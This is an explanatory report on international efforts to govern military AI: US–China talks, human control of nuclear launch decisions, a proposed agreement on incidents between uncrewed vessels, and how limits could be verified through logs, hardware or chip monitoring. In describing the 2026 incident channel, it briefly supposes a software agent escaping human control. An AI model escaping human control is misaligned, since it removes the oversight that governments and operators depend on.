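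US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about US restrictions on their technology industry. They issued no joint statement and set no date for another round. The choice of delegates probably limited what they could settle. The National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation, while the Chinese foreign ministry sent the head of its North American department, whose main job was handling relations between the two countries.

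The most specific result came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Biden left office two months later, and at the next leaders' meeting, in South Korea in October 2025, Donald Trump and Xi focused mainly on trade and announced nothing on military AI.

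AI returned to the agenda in 2026. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky's Associated Press report *Bessent* (2026). Later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. The White House statement called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing's called it the "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both.

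Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. It is also unclear whether the channel covers weapons. Bessent described it as a way to report serious incidents involving a country's AI models, which fits a software agent escaping human control better than a drone going off course.

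Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the Lima commitment, which covers only nuclear weapons. But the Chinese government's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records only a general remark by Xi that the two countries should keep AI under human control. The longer Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), reports that Trump named "super intelligence" as a field for cooperation, but it does not mention military decisions either. After Lima, by contrast, both governments published the nuclear commitment.

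Bessent's wording also changed within the same interview, from human involvement in "any military decisions" to involvement in "major" actions. A strike by a single drone, such as the one that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, would probably not count as major. A person can also be "involved" by approving a mission hours before the weapon picks its target. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

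### Unofficial talks

Experts had been discussing these subjects for years in Track II dialogues, talks between people who do not represent their governments but often have contacts in them. In 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began a series on AI and security. Two of its leading figures were John Allen, a retired US Marine general who then headed Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Participants worked on common definitions and on possible limits to the military use of AI.

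The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" for AI of any kind. For example, no system should carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction.

The evidence that these unofficial talks influenced officials is circumstantial. The Brookings series started four years before Woodside, and its members could brief people in power. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva during 2023 with the knowledge of the White House and Chinese officials. But the United States already had a policy of human control over nuclear weapons, so it did not need academics to suggest the sentence agreed in Lima. The talks may have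 mattered more in China, where officials had said less in public about AI and nuclear weapons, though that is hard to establish from outside.

### AI that warns, advises or launches

A nuclear power could use AI at several points before a launch. Software might search satellite and radar data for signs of an incoming attack. It might estimate the size of the attack and rank possible responses for a leader. Or it might send the launch order itself.

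Letting a machine order a nuclear launch is the most alarming of these uses and the easiest to give up, since few leaders want to surrender that power. The Soviet Union came close to automating this decision with Perimeter, a system for passing on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership, but according to most published accounts it still needed officers at the last step.

AI that provides warning or advice is harder to regulate because it could help or harm. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alert as a false alarm. Better software might have avoided that mistake, or it might have made a different one with such apparent confidence that the officer believed it. If a president has ten minutes to decide and nobody has time to check the machine's assessment, the president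 still formally controls the decision but has little basis for rejecting the assessment.

The Lima sentence covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it rules out a launch that no human ordered. It does not cover AI used for early warning or advice, or AI in conventional forces, such as software for finding missile submarines, which could make a country fear for its deterrent. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had gone further by committing to human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" plausibly includes the warning that reaches the president.

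Russia had made no comparable promise when Biden and Xi met. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by the American researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, suggests that nuclear powers agree both to strict human control of launches and to a ban on nuclear weapons carried by uncrewed vehicles. Russia has developed Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo with its own reactor. Russia could keep Poseidon under the rule on human control, because a human could still order its launch, but the ban would prohibit it.

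The General Assembly first took up AI in nuclear command and control in 2025. In Resolution 80/23, adopted on 1 December, it demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. In committee, 118 states had voted for it and 9 against, with 44 abstaining (*NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). Every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted no (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026). The Arms Control Association reported that the United States and Russia both opposed the resolution.

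Neither the United States nor China supported a demand that resembled what their leaders had affirmed a year earlier. This may be partly because the resolution covers the whole command system, while the Lima statement covered only the final decision. Nuclear powers also tend to resist texts that tie their conduct to disarmament. Mennesson and Harjani still value the resolution as a way to continue the discussion. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) is less hopeful, citing rivalry among the powers and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

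### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Horowitz and Scharre also proposed several confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce the risk of accidents and misunderstandings without limiting weapons. One was an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement.

Before the 1972 agreement, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other at close range and sometimes collided. Under the agreement, both navies promised to keep clear of each other's ships, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at them, and to use agreed signals. They also gave notice of dangerous exercises and met every year to review complaints. The agreement was formal, but it did not require either navy to give up any ships.

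It relied on captains who could see a danger and turn away. An autonomous vessel follows instructions written in advance, and its opponent does not know what they are. Suppose two rival states each send an uncrewed patrol boat to a reef that both claim. One boat has instructions to follow any foreign vessel at 300 metres. The other treats anything within 500 metres as a threat and cuts across its path. Both work as designed, and they collide. Each government then has to guess whether an officer on the other side ordered a ramming.

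An incidents agreement could set a minimum distance of, say, 1,000 metres and require both boats to slow down and turn away if they came closer. The boats would broadcast a signal identifying them as uncrewed and would not point weapons or targeting radar at each other. If they collided anyway, duty officers would call each other within the hour, and the two navies would later compare the boats' logs. These rules would probably have kept the boats apart. If not, both governments would at least have had an explanation before either sent a crewed warship.

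The agreement would not settle who owns the reef or stop a government that wanted a collision. It might even give that government an excuse, by letting it blame the software for a collision it had ordered. The agreement might not prevent seizures either. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines, in view of the US ship that was about to recover it, and China returned it five days later. A navy may find it easier to take a craft with nobody aboard, though the owner also has less reason to fight over it.

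The United States and China already have somewhere to negotiate such rules. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) reports that their militaries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 and reviewed how each had applied their existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) reports that a separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington two weeks earlier. The two sides agreed the encounter rules in 2014 and 2015, mainly for crewed ships and aircraft. The rules may need to mention uncrewed boats explicitly, because the law of the sea defines a warship as having an officer in command and a crew.

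### Do soft commitments replace binding rules?

Campaigners for a treaty object that political declarations let governments appear responsible while they keep building what they like. A state can answer demands for a ban by pointing to its endorsement of a text that does not contain one. The promises are also easy to abandon. The United States endorsed the Seoul blueprint in September 2024 and declined to endorse its successor 17 months later, without having to withdraw from anything or give notice.

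Defenders reply that governments rarely accept binding limits on a technology they have not yet learned to discuss. Common terms, legal reviews and testing standards would help treaty negotiators. There is a precedent in space law, where non-binding principles adopted by the UN General Assembly in 1963 became the basis of a binding treaty in 1967.

The evidence so far is mixed. Seven states led the attempt to secure a negotiating mandate in the CCW before November's conference. Four of them (Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama) had endorsed the A Coruña text, so signing it did not weaken their interest in a treaty. But Türkiye, which opposes binding rules, signed too. The space precedent also depended on the United States and the Soviet Union both wanting a treaty by 1967, and neither the United States nor Russia is now pressing for one on autonomous weapons.

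## Could limits on military AI be verified, and do earlier treaties offer a model?

States can check a limit on missiles because missiles are large, few and slow to build. Much of military AI is software, which outsiders cannot count, so researchers have proposed checking records of attacks, visible hardware or the chips that train large models instead. Each method would miss some important weapons. States obeyed a few earlier treaties without inspections, but mostly when their armies had to give up little.

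### How New START worked

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. To help verify compliance, the two governments exchanged data on the number, type and location of their weapons, and every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Russia also gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its Votkinsk factory, which helped American satellites track it.

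Each side could also make 18 inspections a year at short notice. On ten of them, at operational bases, inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the number stayed visible. By 2020 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications, according to *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The negotiators agreed to count each bomber as one warhead, even if it could carry 16 or more, because its weapons normally sat in storage and inspectors would have found nothing on board to count.

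Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, and Russia stopped supplying information on its forces, according to NTI, a Washington non-profit. The United States withheld its own data in response. American intelligence could still follow Russian forces fairly closely. FAS's *The Aftermath* notes that the State Department reported Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

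New START's checks worked for as long as both governments wanted them to. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the main limits for another year, without verification, but the United States did not respond. On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement set out no steps towards limits on arsenals, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they gave no timetable.

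### Why software is harder to check

These methods work poorly for AI. A state can copy a targeting program at no cost, so a declared number of copies would be meaningless. Satellite images can show a drone on a runway, but not what software it carries. Civilian and military uses also overlap. The code that helps a delivery drone avoid lorries can also help an armed drone target them, and the company that wrote it may have no military customers.

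A state can also add autonomy with a software update. A drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that attacks without it may be the same aircraft with a different setting. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth point out in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that a state could install the banned version after inspectors had left, far more easily than it could build more missiles. New START capped spare launchers partly to slow a "breakout", in which a state quickly exceeds a treaty's limits. A software breakout could take an afternoon, leaving the other side almost no time to respond. Time to respond is one of the conditions on which Dafoe thought AI compared badly with other fields.

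Foreign intelligence services may notice an army preparing to use an autonomous weapon, because the army has to test it, write instructions for it and train soldiers to use it.

### Inspections that reveal too much

A state usually won't open its bases and source code to inspectors, though in principle it could. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explains why. Inspectors need enough access to detect cheating, but the same access may show them where the host is weak. If they learn too much, their own government may do better by breaking the agreement and using what they learned.

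Iraq in the 1990s is their starkest case. To confirm that Iraq had given up its banned weapons, inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden its weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspections to protect the regime, and American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons.

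Coe and Vaynman's model has one state that may arm in secret and another that rewards it for not doing so. Without inspections, an agreement can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is what a cheater expects to lose. S is the value the agreement saves by avoiding an arms race or war, so it is the most the other state can offer for compliance. The cheater loses S in two cases. The secret effort may succeed, with probability λ, and everyone then sees it. If it has not yet succeeded, the other side may detect it, with probability τ. The right side is what the cheater expects to gain. G is the advantage of having the new weapon rather than being punished for cheating, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ discounts the future.

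For a drone fleet that needs only a software update, k and τ are both close to zero. The condition then reduces to S ≥ G, so the agreement lasts only if it saves at least as much as a cheater could gain. Even that is optimistic, because the model assumes that other states learn at once when a secret effort succeeds, and an army could hide a software upgrade until it went to war.

Inspections raise the chance of detection, and negotiators have sometimes managed to limit what inspectors learn. In the 1980s American officials proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final treaty, signed in 1987, relied on narrower access. At a Soviet missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.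 Scharre and Lamberth suggest that future software checks might similarly confirm how an AI program behaves without exposing its code. Such checks would reveal fewer secrets but would not prevent a later update unless the monitoring was continuous.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why this conflict is worse for some technologies. It assesses 24 technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armies and the economy rely on them. Nuclear plants for power and for weapons look alike, so inspectors have to go inside. But a visit to a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, and governments have been willing to allow such visits.

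Military and civilian versions of drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology, motor vehicles and space technology since the 1970s are hard to tell apart, and these technologies are in use almost everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and found only one arms control agreement in it, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. Military AI seems to belong there too. But five technologies are a small sample, and the leading users of drones had strong reasons to keep them whether or not limits could be verified.

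### Records of each attack

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a way to check human control without inspecting all of a weapon's software. They belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that supports a ban. Their scheme relies on a tamper-evident record of every attack:

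1. The control system records what the operator saw, the order to attack, the time and the person responsible.
2. Software turns the record into a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record.
3. The state sends the hash to a treaty organisation and keeps the record itself.
4. The organisation later asks for particular records, at random or because an attack looks suspicious, and checks them against the hashes.

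A state that keeps secure records reveals only a few of them, after the event, which eases the conflict between transparency and security. Altmann defended this approach again in *Verification Is Possible* (2024). By then, around 40 countries had armed uncrewed aircraft.

Randomly checking attack logs can be an effective way to detect violations. If 1% of logged attacks broke the rule, a check of 100 logs would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of finding at least one violation, and a check of 300 would have about a 95% chance. If only one logged attack in 1,000 broke the rule, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 logs to have a 95% chance. These figures assume that inspectors can recognise a violation from the record.

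None of these checks would reveal attacks left out of the log. A state could log 9,000 lawful attacks, omit 1,000 autonomous ones and pass an inspection of every record it had declared. Investigators would need wreckage, video or witnesses that placed an omitted attack at a particular time and location. They could then ask for the matching record, and a missing hash would be hard to explain. That might work for a single notorious strike like the one in Zaporizhzhia, but it would be much slower on a front where thousands of drones attack each week.

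Even accurate logs would not be enough to verify limits on some systems. If a drone loses its radio link, the control station can record the launch but not what the drone does afterwards, and any record on board may be destroyed with it. Targeting software for analysts, such as Project Maven, would also pass inspection, because the log would show a person ordering the strike even if that person had simply accepted the software's suggestion. AI that warns of a nuclear attack would have no engagements to log.

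Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, would add routine inspections of factories and bases, and expected national intelligence to detect any violation large enough to matter strategically. They thought no state would risk a violation for "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". That description was fair in 2013, but armies that have seen jamming bring down remotely piloted drones in Ukraine will value autonomy much more highly.

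### Limits on hardware and behaviour

If inspectors cannot see the software, a treaty could limit the hardware instead. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of small drones that attack people in swarms. States could ban all armed drones below a certain size, autonomous or not. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile, including those with conventional warheads, because it was hard to tell from a distance which ones were nuclear.

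The rule would be clear, but armies that obeyed it would lose the small piloted drones on which both sides in Ukraine depend, as well as the autonomous ones. Home-made armed quadcopters would still be hard to find, and larger drones, uncrewed ships and loitering missiles above the size limit could run any software.

States could instead regulate behaviour that others can observe, as in the proposed agreement on incidents between uncrewed boats. A navy can see whether a boat kept its distance without reading its code. This suits peacetime patrols, when both sides are watching and neither wants a fight. This approach would not cover AI inside command centres and nuclear warning systems, which an adversary can't observe. Good behaviour in peacetime is also weak evidence of how a system would behave in wartime, since a software update can change it overnight.

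### Chips and large training runs

The computers that train the largest AI models are easier to find than the models themselves, because they fill data centres that use a great deal of electricity and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues set out six ways to check compliance with rules on AI that uses thousands of high-end chips. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Much of this technology has yet to be built or tested against determined opponents.

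A lower threshold would catch more but require far more monitoring. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published a draft treaty that would put every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips under supervision. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, and it would affect armed forces only as one of many users of large models.

Chip monitoring could therefore help with the race for general-purpose AI that worried Dafoe. It could also limit very large models for military planning or hacking, if governments let inspectors into their classified data centres. It would do little about drones, because a program that recognises vehicles needs far less training than a leading language model, and the Zaporizhzhia drone ran its software on a single small computer. Chip monitoring also wouldn't recover models that armies have already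 copied.

### What made earlier agreements last

Verification only partly explains why some agreements lasted. In 2019 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas drew two hopeful lessons from nuclear weapons: established norms can slow their spread, and organised groups of experts can help bring about arms control. The record partly supports the first point. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and nine have them today. But nuclear weapons also require enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make, and no comparable material limits the spread of AI.

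Maas's third, less encouraging lesson is that complex systems suffer "normal accidents", failures that arise from interactions between their parts and that careful operators cannot always prevent. He concluded that promises of meaningful human control are largely inadequate for many military uses of AI. A person who approves each strike can still be part of a system that fails in ways nobody foresaw. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, notes that some experts reject the nuclear comparison altogether because they see it as a distraction from what is new about AI.

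Scharre and Lamberth compared a much wider range of cases, from ancient bans on poison to New START. They found that states want arms control when a weapon seems horrible and has limited military value, and that military value matters most. Agreements are then more likely to work if it is clear what they ban, armies can realistically comply, others can see whether they do, and few countries need to take part. Whether an agreement was legally binding made little difference. In wartime, armies held back mainly because they feared the enemy would retaliate in kind.

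Scharre and Lamberth's findings suggest a weakness in the two-tier approach in the UN's rolling text. They found that outright bans on a weapon generally lasted better than rules allowing it in some circumstances. Before the Second World War, governments tried to restrict which ships submarines could sink and which places aircraft could bomb, but those restraints collapsed during the war. Limits on an autonomous weapon's targets, area and duration are rules of the same kind. A commander under pressure could stretch them gradually, and the enemy might not be able to tell.

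### The ban on blinding lasers

Campaigners often cite the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers because states agreed to it before any army had used the weapon widely, though a Chinese company was already offering one for sale that year. The protocol prohibits using laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness or transferring them to anyone, but it doesn't expressly prohibit making or storing them. It also exempts blindness that results incidentally from the lawful use of other lasers, such as those that measure distance or guide bombs.

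The protocol on blinding laser weapons has no inspections, and states had little reason to insist on them. Armies could still use laser rangefinders and "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily. A state that cheated would have gained little, and a group of soldiers with burnt retinas would have been strong evidence of the violation. Vaynman and Volpe list laser weapons among the cases in which governments were content to rely on their own intelligence gathering.

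Autonomous weapons leave no such evidence, because a crater looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target. Autonomy is also harder to define than a blinding laser, which does one thing, because it is a way of operating that can appear in a ship's gun, a missile or a quadcopter. The difference in military value is probably decisive. An army that gives up blinding lasers can still use dazzlers, but the obvious substitute for an autonomous drone is a remotely piloted one, which fails when the enemy jams its signal.

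The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people most resembles the laser protocol, since it defines the banned weapons by their purpose and the rule is fairly simple. But enemy soldiers are among the main targets in any war, so armies would give up much more under this ban than under the laser protocol. China's much narrower proposal would resemble the protocol mainly in that armies would give up little.

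### Landmines and cluster munitions

The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions are the main precedents for a treaty outside the CCW. In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed to restrict mines but not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban, which they signed in Ottawa in 1997. Norway led a similar effort that produced a 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Neither treaty has a permanent inspection body, but members must report on the destruction of their stocks.

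Members of the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and by the end of 2023 members of the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. The bans also affected some countries that stayed out. The United States never joined the mine treaty, yet for many years it used almost no anti-personnel mines. Russia, China, India and Pakistan joined neither treaty, and Russia has used both weapons in Ukraine.

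Both bans look simple, but Scharre and Lamberth observe that their definitions contain complicated compromises. The cluster treaty exempts munitions that contain fewer than ten small bombs if each weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and can destroy or deactivate itself electronically. Its drafters counted automatic target detection as a safeguard because a bomb that detects a vehicle is less likely to litter a field with explosives. Manufacturers of autonomous weapons make much the same argument today. The drafters of the two earlier treaties had decades of evidence about the harm, but negotiators would have to decide which autonomous weapons to exempt before many armed forces had settled how to use them.

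Some members that feel threatened by a country outside the treaties are now leaving them or suspending their obligations. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the mine treaty, citing the danger from Russia, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations under the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. The United States had agreed in 2024 to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first member to do so.

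The five countries joined when a land war with Russia seemed remote and changed their minds when it no longer did. A treaty on autonomous weapons that Russia did not join would require the same governments to give up a newer and probably more useful weapon while the threat is at its height.
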